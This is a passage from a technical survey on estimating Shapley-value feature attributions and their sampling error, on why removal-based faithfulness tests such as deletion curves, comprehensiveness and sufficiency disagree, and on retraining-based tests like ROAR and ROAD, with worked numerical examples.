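### Reruns, second estimators and sums

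Rerunning a randomised estimator with different seeds shows how much its results vary from run to run. Ten runs give only a rough figure, since a standard deviation computed from ten numbers is typically off by about a quarter. The runs are best compared on whatever will be reported. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) compared rankings across seeds and found that a low mean squared error was only weakly related to a stable ranking.

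Rerunning an estimator doesn't reveal errors that are the same every time. A tree surrogate without a correction can converge to the wrong scores no matter how many coalitions it is given, and a trained explainer returns identical scores for the same input even if they are wrong. A second estimator with different weaknesses can expose such errors. Suppose a tree surrogate gives a feature 0.21 and permutation sampling gives it 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.01. The difference of 0.05 is 3.5 times its standard error of 0.014, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The surrogate is the more likely source of the error because permutation sampling is unbiased.

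The two estimators need separate samples. In the three-feature example, permutation sampling and paired regression returned the same wrong scores because they used the same four coalitions. Liu and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, since many seemingly different estimators have the same main error term if they use similar surrogates and sampling probabilities.

Those wrong scores also add up to exactly 1. Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and OddSHAP produce the right total by construction, so a correct total doesn't show that their individual scores are accurate. Giving each of the three features 1/3 would also produce the right total, without any sampling. For methods that don't impose the total, such as SVARM and maximum sample reuse, a wrong total means there is an error, but a correct total is still possible when errors cancel.

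### When can two features be ranked?

Suppose two features have estimated scores of 0.040 and 0.035, each with an independent standard error of 0.005. Their difference is 0.005, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.005^2+0.005^2}\approx0.0071.$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.009 to 0.019. It contains zero, so the data don't show which feature has the higher score. Covert and Lee's rule would still allow the run to stop here if the scores span a range of 0.5, because the standard error of 0.005 is 1 per cent of that range. Meeting the rule is therefore weak evidence that small scores have been estimated precisely relative to their size.

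Quadrupling the budget halves the standard errors to 0.0025. If the estimates stay the same, the interval for the difference between the two scores still contains zero, running from −0.002 to 0.012. Excluding zero would take about 7.7 times the original budget. Even then, new estimates would differ from the old ones, and if the true difference were 0.005, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 16 times the original budget. If the two scores are equal, a larger budget will not help to rank them.

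This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. In general, the variance of the difference for one sample is

$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\text{Cov}_{ij},$$

so errors that move together make ranking easier. In permutation sampling they can move apart. In the three-feature example, whichever of features 2 and 3 arrives second gets their whole interaction. The covariance of their contributions is −0.0225, and the variance of the difference is 0.11 per order, compared with 0.065 if the errors were independent. Anyone who combines the separate standard errors as if they were independent would therefore be too confident. The safe approach is to record the difference within each order and compute the standard error from those differences.

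*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) presents a sampling method designed around this covariance. Each round draws a size uniformly from 0 to $d$, then a random coalition $S$ of that size, and measures $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\setminus\{i\})$ for every feature $i$. This takes $d+1$ evaluations, as many as one order, and the estimates are unbiased. Every feature is measured against the same coalition, so the interaction between features 2 and 3 is included in both their measurements when both are in $S$. The variance of their difference falls to 0.048 per round. Pairing each order with its reverse gives a lower variance in this small example, 0.03 per order. In the paper's experiments, the method that estimated all scores most accurately was not always the best at finding the top $k$ features.

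### Certifying a ranking or the top features

With many features, an analyst must compare many pairs, and choosing the apparent winner before testing it favours features whose importance was overestimated by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that accounts for this selection. It checks whether the top-ranked feature is truly more important than all the others, then whether the second is more important than all those below it, and stops at the first failure. The ranks verified up to that point are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test reduces to the comparison above, with a threshold of 1.96 standard errors for $\alpha=0.05$.

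The experiments used neural networks on five tabular data sets with 12 to 30 features, with each estimator run 50 times on 30 inputs per data set. The error rate never exceeded the permitted level, but few ranks passed the test. On the German Credit data with $\alpha=0.05$, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

It is tempting to add samples until the test succeeds, but this invalidates it. If two features have equal scores and someone tests them at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false success is about 19 per cent. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions:

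- **SPRT-SHAP** replaces the test with a sequential one that remains valid however often one looks. It works with KernelSHAP but is cautious, and usually failed to certify the order of the top five features within its budget.
- **StableSHAP** discards the samples of two features whenever it cannot separate them. It calculates how many new samples should be enough, and draws them afresh. This requires an estimator that samples each feature separately.

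Both tests assume that the estimates are normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, object that real estimates rarely meet the first two conditions. Goldwasser and Hooker found their tests somewhat cautious even for KernelSHAP, whose errors are mildly correlated. Chen, Tang and Allen's method doesn't replace these tests for a single prediction, because it ranks features by importance across a whole data set and fits new models to random parts of the data.

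Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the order of those reasons may not matter. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks only for the set of $k$ features with the highest scores. It accepts a feature if its score is at most $\varepsilon$ below the $k$-th highest, and allows a probability $\delta$ of failure. It computes a confidence interval for each feature's score and stops sampling when the lowest lower limit among the current top $k$ is no more than $\varepsilon$ below the highest upper limit among the rest. If the estimator can sample features separately, SHAP@k draws new samples for the two features that set those limits. On credit data, this took about a fifth as many samples on average as shrinking every feature's interval to a width of $\varepsilon$. The intervals allow for the number of features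 but not for repeated checking, so the true failure rate may be higher than $\delta$.

When neighbouring features are too close to separate, the analyst can group them into tiers. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) suggests this for uncertainty within tree models, and it also works for sampling error. For example, four independent estimates might be 0.200, 0.040, 0.035 and 0.010, again with standard errors of 0.005. After allowing for all six pairs, two estimates must differ by more than about 0.019 to be distinguished at the 95 per cent level. The first feature is therefore in the top tier, the second and third share the next, and the fourth is in the bottom tier.

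Another option is to certify how much of the total a group of features accounts for. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes lower confidence limits that hold for all scores at once, then adds features to the group until their limits sum to, say, 90 per cent of the total. By the efficiency axiom, the remaining scores then sum to at most 10 per cent of the total, though some may still be large if positive and negative scores cancel out.

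### What a larger budget does not reduce

Sampled coalitions are only one source of variation. With an interventional value function, software often draws a fixed set of background rows, such as 100, and uses them for every coalition. More coalitions then bring the estimate closer to the exact scores for those 100 rows, which differ from the scores for the whole data distribution. For permutation sampling with $n$ orders and $B$ fixed rows, the variance of a score is

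$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{B},$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the feature's fixed-baseline score varies from row to row. If each source contributes a standard error of 0.005, the combined standard error is 0.0071. Quadrupling the number of orders reduces it only to 0.0056, and no number of orders brings it below 0.005. Drawing a new row for every order, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do, makes both parts shrink together.

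*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined repeated KernelSHAP runs with different background rows, using a transformer for tabular data. The scores barely changed between runs when measured by overall distance. On two data sets, the top feature on average across five runs ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of individual runs. On a third, the Give Me Some Credit data, the figure was only 70 per cent, and a better way of choosing the rows raised it to 80 per cent. Rerunning an estimator with new coalitions but the same background rows would not reveal this variation.

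Random model outputs, as when a language model writes a new answer for each call, add a third source of error. Covert and Lee show that the regression still converges to the Shapley values of the average output if the randomness is drawn anew for every sampled coalition. Estimators usually evaluate the empty and full coalitions once and reuse the results, so an error in the difference between the two values enters every score, divided by the number of features $d$. If both values have a standard deviation of 0.1, each score in a model with ten features has a standard error of 0.014 from this cause alone. Repeating those two calls many times and averaging the results reduces this error. Witter and colleagues found Regression MSR with trees particularly resistant to noise in $v$.

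An analyst can separate these sources by varying one while holding the others fixed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) does this by repeating the estimate of each marginal contribution for the same order. Differences between the repetitions come from noise in the value function, and the additional spread between orders comes from sampling them.

| Source | How to reveal it | How to reduce it |
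|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | New coalitions, same rows | More coalitions |
| Fixed background rows | New rows, many coalitions | More rows, or a new row for each order |
| Random outputs | Repeated calls for the same coalition | More answers, especially for the empty and full coalitions |
| Systematic error in $v$ | A different approximation of $v$ | A better approximation of $v$ |

Sampling more orders does not reduce the systematic error in $v$, as the bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* showed. Reruns and second estimators that use the same approximation of $v$ will agree on the same wrong scores.

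High precision in the scores is sometimes not worth the extra sampling. *SkillShapley* (2026) divides credit among the steps of a language-model agent's instructions, using rewards from a few benchmark tasks. With five pass-or-fail tasks, for example, the success rate can change only in increments of 0.2. The method measures its standard error relative to this increment, so that it doesn't keep sampling to refine smaller differences.

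An estimate can pass all these checks and still misdescribe the model, as the exact conditional Shapley values do in Janzing's two-feature example.

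## What do tests that remove features measure, and why do they disagree?

Most tests of faithfulness remove features from the input and check whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies. Removing a feature should change the output a lot if its score is high and little if its score is near zero. Many metrics are based on this idea, and they often rank the same attributions differently.

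### Six removal tests

The deletion curve starts from the full input and removes features in order, from the highest score to the lowest. The insertion curve starts with no features and adds them in the same order. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores, the curves are

$$\text{deletion: } v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{insertion: } v(T_k),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,d.$$

With a good ranking, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. A small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve therefore count as good scores.

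In the three-feature example, the Shapley values of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give the order 1, 2, 3. Deleting the features in that order lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, 0.1 and then 0. With straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.467. Inserting them in the same order raises the output from 0 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 1, which gives an area of 0.567. The leave-one-out scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 give the order 2, 3, 1, with a deletion area of 0.533 and an insertion area of 0.500. The Shapley order does better on both tests because its deletion area is lower and its insertion area is higher.

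Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a selected set of features $R$, usually those with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for text classifiers:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=v(N)-v(N\setminus R),\qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=v(N)-v(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the selected features are removed, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features remain, so a lower score is better, despite the name.

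The four tests so far use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the scores, which it treats as predictions of how far the output will fall:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. If 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is missing, $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of the removed features' scores, and infidelity is the mean squared difference between this sum and the actual drop. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets $S$ of a fixed size $n$ and computes the correlation between the same two quantities:

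$$\text{FC}=\text{Corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus S),\ \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)$$

The table applies all six tests to the example. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the single feature with the highest score, which is feature 1 for the Shapley values and feature 2 for leave-one-out:

| Test | Better if | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | low | **0.467** | 0.533 |
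| Insertion area | high | **0.567** | 0.500 |
| Sufficiency | low | **0.5** | 0.8 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| Infidelity, removing one feature | low | 0.015 | **0** |
| Infidelity, removing two features | low | **0.018** | 0.073 |
| Faithfulness correlation, $n=1$ | high | −0.33 | **1** |
| Faithfulness correlation, $n=2$ | high | **0.89** | −0.72 |

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single feature from the full input, and it does best on the three tests that remove features the same way. When infidelity and faithfulness correlation remove two features instead of one, leave-one-out no longer does best, even though the model, the scores and the formula stay the same.

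None of these tests measures estimation error. Suppose an estimator returns 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, where the first two values are each off by 0.05. Removing features in the resulting order, 2, 1, 3, gives a deletion area of 0.400, which is better than the 0.467 for the exact Shapley values.

### What is enough and what is needed

Sufficiency measures how close a feature comes to supporting the output on its own. Feature 1 does better on this measure because it gives an output of 0.5 alone, while feature 2 gives 0.2. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output depends on a feature, by removing that feature from the full input. Removing feature 2 lowers the output more than removing feature 1 does, because it also removes the interaction between features 2 and 3.

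A feature can be enough without being needed, and vice versa. In the earlier "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" example, with a baseline of 0, either feature is enough on its own, so neither is needed. With AND instead of OR, both are needed and neither is enough on its own.

The two formulas make the comprehensiveness of a set equal to the sufficiency of its complement. In the example, $\text{COMP}(\{1\})$ and $\text{SUFF}(\{2,3\})$ are both 0.2 because both use the output for features 2 and 3. A set's own comprehensiveness and sufficiency therefore depend on two different coalitions, and their values need not rise or fall together. Similarly, the insertion curve for one order uses the same coalitions as the deletion curve for the reverse order.

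The results also depend on the number of features selected, and both reverse when that number is two. The Shapley order then selects {1, 2} and leave-one-out selects {2, 3}. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 for the Shapley order and 0.5 for leave-one-out, while sufficiency is 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. Feature 1 is the best single feature to keep, but features 2 and 3 are the best pair, so no ranking can be best at both sizes.

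Researchers therefore usually average over several sizes. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1 to 5 per cent for long ones, and measures the drop in log-probability instead of probability. Averaged over one and two features, the Shapley order in the example scores best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it would not with a different choice of sizes.

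### Three choices behind every test

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite ways. Their proof is a single model with four features. The output is 20 with all features present, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and select the two highest-scoring features of each:

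| Attribution | Selected features | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each test ranks a different attribution first, so any two tests rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the output. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real models.

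Shanklin and colleagues then write eight published tests in one form, which separates three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which changed inputs the test sets against the original.
- **Assessment:** which response of the model counts in the attribution's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the test combines the results into one number.

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can use the same comparisons, but infidelity averages squared errors, while faithfulness correlation computes a correlation. Doubling every score in an attribution therefore leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. Comprehensiveness and deletion area both measure the drop in output when features are removed, but deletion area uses sets of every size.

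Tests can also disagree about features that count against a prediction. Suppose an attribution ranks such a feature highly, and removing it raises the output. This rise lowers the attribution's comprehensiveness score. A related test, prediction gap on important features, measures the absolute change, so the same rise improves the attribution's score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each test defines a different quantity, so measuring each quantity more precisely would not bring the tests closer together. In their view, faithfulness means accurately describing the model's behaviour, but a list of scores doesn't determine what that description is. People can read a high score as a sign that the output needs the feature, as a sign that the feature is enough, or as a forecast of how much the output would change. The appropriate test depends on which reading the user needs.

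This explanation accounts well for the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It applies less clearly to technical details such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some of these details are part of the quantity's definition or part of how a test measures it.

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) also base the choice on how the explanation will be used. A loan applicant who acts on a listed feature needs the decision to change, so the list should contain no false positives. A scientist looking for unknown protein interactions can discard false positives but would not notice a missing feature. They also found that researchers use the same word for different formulas and different words for the same formula, so calling a method "faithful" means little without giving the formula.

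### Reasons for refusing a loan

These choices can matter a lot, for example in the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the rules do not prescribe a method for selecting those reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Fixed-baseline Shapley values divide the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest values.

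Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks the notice that scores highest on one removal test. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors, drawn with the same weights as KernelSHAP, with the reference applicant's values. The score is the correlation between the fall in the log-odds and the share of the notice's factors that were replaced. Anyone who adopts the method therefore also accepts this test's comparisons and needs a reason for them.

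The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the reference applicant should be someone who was only just approved. One example in the official interpretation likewise compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrate it with a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of each variable.

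Interactions are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and a high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

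Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here as well. Together, the four factors raise the log-odds by 9.5. Late payments and inquiries alone raise them by 5.5, more than any other pair, so the Shapley notice is best on sufficiency. Correcting both would also lower the log-odds by 5.5, but correcting late payments and credit use would lower them by 7, so the Shapley notice is not best on comprehensiveness.

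Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notices do not determine how to treat interactions. A lender could partly avoid the problem by also checking whether correcting any factor not named in the notice would have changed the decision, which takes only one model call per factor.

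### How reliable are the tests?

Researchers noticed the disagreements well before anyone had a general explanation for them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods from psychology, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results. They used four attribution methods to explain a small image classifier's predictions on 10,000 images, and added an edge detector, which ignores the model, as a baseline.

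They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. Alpha equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any test was 0.48. A low value doesn't prove that the test is noisy, because different methods could be better on different images. Either way, an average over many images is little help in choosing which method to trust for the next one.

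Sarpong and Commey also found that removing the highest-scoring pixels first and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first gave opposite rankings of the methods. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those with an average colour destroys little information, so the output barely changes. Switching the replacement pixels from an average colour to random colours also changed the results of the same deletion test, with correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 between the two versions. The study covers one model and one data set, but it shows that a method can do well in a removal test without using the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that nobody should rely on a single test, and that reports should include the disagreements between tests.

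Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, looked for the best test instead. They define a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, they paired attributions from established methods with random scores and assumed that the random ones were worse. Across three text data sets, the averages for the two classifiers were:

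| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with output | 67–73% | 71–75% | one per token |
| Share of tokens removed before the predicted class changes | 68% | 64% | up to one per token |
| Whether removing the top token changes the class | 8% | 10% | 1 |

The last test does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same result. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and need little computation. But for a single text, each gave the real attribution no better a score than random numbers about a quarter of the time. Telling two real methods apart is presumably harder, and they did not test it.

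Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to improve both tests by replacing full removal with soft removal, which sets random parts of each word's vector to zero in proportion to the word's score. Deleting whole words can produce inputs unlike the training data. Soft removal avoids such deletions and also uses the sizes of the scores. Diagnosticity rose from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency. All four figures are well below those of Chan and colleagues, who used other versions of the tests and partly different data, so diagnosticity itself depends heavily on the set-up.

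In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified a fault that soft removal introduced. In the soft sufficiency test, a word's score is also its probability of being kept, so a method with generally higher scores keeps more of the text and therefore gets a better result. For example, if two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the test keeps 1.2 words on average. Squaring the scores to 0.64 and 0.16 leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces that average to 0.8.

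Their remedy raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. In this example, the two sets of scores then become identical. In the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's new attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The two tests still disagreed after the technical bias was removed, which is what one would expect if they measure different things.

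*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language. It edits the model to give a firmer basis for calling one explanation more faithful than another, instead of relying on random scores.

### Optimising the test itself

If a high score on a removal test makes an explanation good, one could search directly for the explanation with the highest score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) did this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why anyone should find explanations any other way.

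One method searches for the word ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all numbers of top-ranked words. A sentence of 19 words has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, so the method uses beam search. It tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best candidates, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until the ranking is complete. On film reviews, beam search scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME, which fits a local linear model, and 0.58 for SHAP. Beam search was also slightly faster than LIME.

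Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, so Zhou and Shah also tried the optimised rankings on four other removal tests. The rankings did best on one, where removing 25 per cent of the words was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 28 per cent for LIME and 36 per cent for SHAP. They were competitive on two more. On the fourth test, which Zhou and Shah consider flawed, random scores did best. The optimised rankings also remained among the best after random changes to their order, so they did not depend on a few lucky combinations of words.

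Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to images, where a separate search for every input would be slow. Like FastSHAP, their method Ra-NEM trains a network to produce attributions in a single pass. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise. Training rewards the network when the classifier still assigns a high probability to its original prediction. Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation of the selection so that gradients can be computed.

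The evaluation score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. Averaged over the classifiers tested, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (which averages over random masks) and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM was best on three of the four classifiers but fifth on the older network VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. So even direct optimisation does not guarantee the best score, because a trained network must predict the ranking for each new image.

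The score also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.20 with zeros, 0.16 with noise and 0.06 with blur. Møller and colleagues point out that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's training had also used all three replacements, so one not used in training would have been a stronger check.

Their training also targets insertion more directly than deletion, because it only rewards keeping the right pixels. They treat the two areas as equivalent when the replacement is the same, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-scoring features first. The usual deletion curve removes the highest-scoring features first, and the two goals can then conflict. In the three-feature example, the order 1, 2, 3 has the best insertion area, 0.567. The order 2, 1, 3 has the best deletion area, 0.400, but its insertion area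 is 0.467.

### A goal or a piece of evidence?

There is a good case for letting a test's score define the goal of an attribution. Zhou and Shah argue that definitions and tests are interchangeable, because every test defines an explanation, the one that scores highest, and every explanation defines a test, the distance from it. Leave-one-out scores achieve a perfect faithfulness correlation on any model when the test removes one feature at a time. Similarly, if infidelity removes sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights, Shapley values have the lowest infidelity of all attributions with the correct total, by a theorem of Charnes and colleagues. On this view, Ra-NEM is as principled as SHAP, and its goal is easier to explain to a user who wants to know which pixels preserve the prediction.

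The opposing view is that a score is no longer independent evidence once a method optimises it. A high insertion area for Ra-NEM shows that the training succeeded and carries over to new images, but not that insertion area was the right thing to optimise. The same problem affects comparisons between methods. *PhaseWin* (2026), which searches for the best order of image regions, relies mainly on insertion and deletion areas for its evaluation. Shapley values will usually score worse in such a comparison because they were not designed to optimise these areas, just as they were not designed to optimise $R^2$ on random masks.

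The two views are compatible if researchers name one test as the goal, optimise it openly, and present substantially different tests as evidence. Møller and colleagues also report how much of an image must be set to zero before the predicted class changes. On one classifier, this was 17 per cent for Ra-NEM and 24 per cent for RISE. But this test is close to a deletion curve that uses one of the replacements from training, so it adds little evidence. A more independent check would use information that the explanation method cannot obtain by querying the model, such as which features someone has deliberately made decisive.

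## Does removing features test the attribution or only confuse the model?

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a husky. Someone blacks out the 500 pixels with the highest attribution scores, and the probability falls to 30 per cent. This may have happened because the attribution found the pixels the classifier relied on, or because the training photographs had no blacked-out pixels and the classifier responds badly to them wherever they are. A photograph with blacked-out pixels, or a sentence with missing words, is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the training data. The removal tests in the previous section usually rely on such inputs.

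Blacking out 500 random pixels is a useful control. If the probability then falls only to 85 per cent, holes in general have little effect on it. The control isn't conclusive, because high-scoring pixels often lie next to each other, and one large hole can lower the probability more than many small ones.

A model's response to a damaged input is still real behaviour, and fixed-baseline Shapley values are defined by such responses. A deletion test that replaces removed features with the same baseline values can therefore fairly check whether an attribution describes that behaviour. The result does not by itself show which pixels the classifier uses in an intact photograph.

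### The fill can decide which attribution wins

The linear model $f=2x_1+x_2$ outputs 1.9 for an image of two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.9. If removed pixels are filled with black, which sets them to 0, removing pixel 1 first gives outputs of 0.9 and then 0, and removing pixel 2 first gives 1.0 and then 0, so an attribution that ranks pixel 1 first has the better deletion curve. If the fill is 0.5 instead, as a heavy blur might produce, removing pixel 1 changes nothing and removing pixel 2 lowers the output to 1.5, so an attribution that ranks pixel 2 first has the better curve.

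This reversal occurs because the two fills define different value functions. The exact Shapley values are 1.0 and 0.9 with the black fill, and 0 and 0.4 with the grey fill. The reversal is not an out-of-distribution effect, because a linear model applies the same weights to every input, however unusual.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument, for linear models, that the best deletion order depends on the fill. If the fill is zero, the best order ranks features by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that ranking by plain gradients is then optimal, but the sign is wrong. The noise raises the output when the weight is positive, and a lower output counts as better in a deletion test,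 so the best order runs from lowest weight to highest. This error doesn't affect the paper's main point.

For a neural network, the fill that replaces removed features also determines how unusual the input is. Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 image classifier and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably across fills such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels.

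Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because 80 per cent of the insertion score, on average, came from strongly out-of-distribution images. The team measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the most similar training image. The insertion curve starts with nothing but fill, so insertion may reward attributions that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

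No fill avoided the problem. The fills that removed more information also made the images more unusual, and the network confidently assigned classes to some images that consisted entirely of fill. A generative model can fill the gap realistically, but this may restore the evidence, as when a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the generator replaces the missing snow with more snow.

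Picard and colleagues propose filling in removed features with an image optimised for each network so that the activations entering its last layer are close to zero. This fill removed information with less distortion than the standard fills, although the optimisation may not find the best such image.

### ROAR trains a new model

An older remedy makes altered inputs familiar by retraining. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

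1. Compute attributions for all training and test images.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels, such as 50 per cent, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the attribution's favour.

On artificial data, accuracy stayed level, as it should, until the removal reached informative features at 75 per cent. The procedure needs separate training for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed. The original study repeated each training five times, so comparing five methods at five shares would take 125 training runs.

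A more basic weakness is that the test never evaluates the model that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose ROAR is applied to Janzing's two-feature model, which returns $x_1$, on data where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. A correct attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit, so ROAR removes $x_1$ everywhere. The retrained model uses $x_2$ instead, so accuracy does not fall and the correct attribution gets the worst possible result. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all copies of redundant information are gone.

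Images contain a lot of redundancy. In a ROAR experiment on the small CIFAR-10 images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels ranked by DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70 per cent were missing. The remaining pixels were therefore enough to train a new classifier, but the original classifier may still have relied on the missing ones.

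### ROAD hides the shape of the mask

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found problems with ROAR's fixed fill value. One problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an attribution picks out a bird exactly, the black area has the shape of the bird, and the new model can learn to recognise the species from its silhouette. Accuracy then stays high, and the attribution gets a poor score even though it found the bird.

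*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduced this leakage with ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. To check how well this hid the mask, the researchers trained a network to detect the filled-in pixels. With half of the pixels missing, detection was much harder than with a fixed fill. In tests of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, results with and without retraining agreed well enough for ROAD to skip retraining. This saves most of the computation and means that the test uses the original model instead of a retrained one.

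ROAR and ROAD both still favour certain mask shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random mask, neither of which uses any information about the model. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained classifier:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
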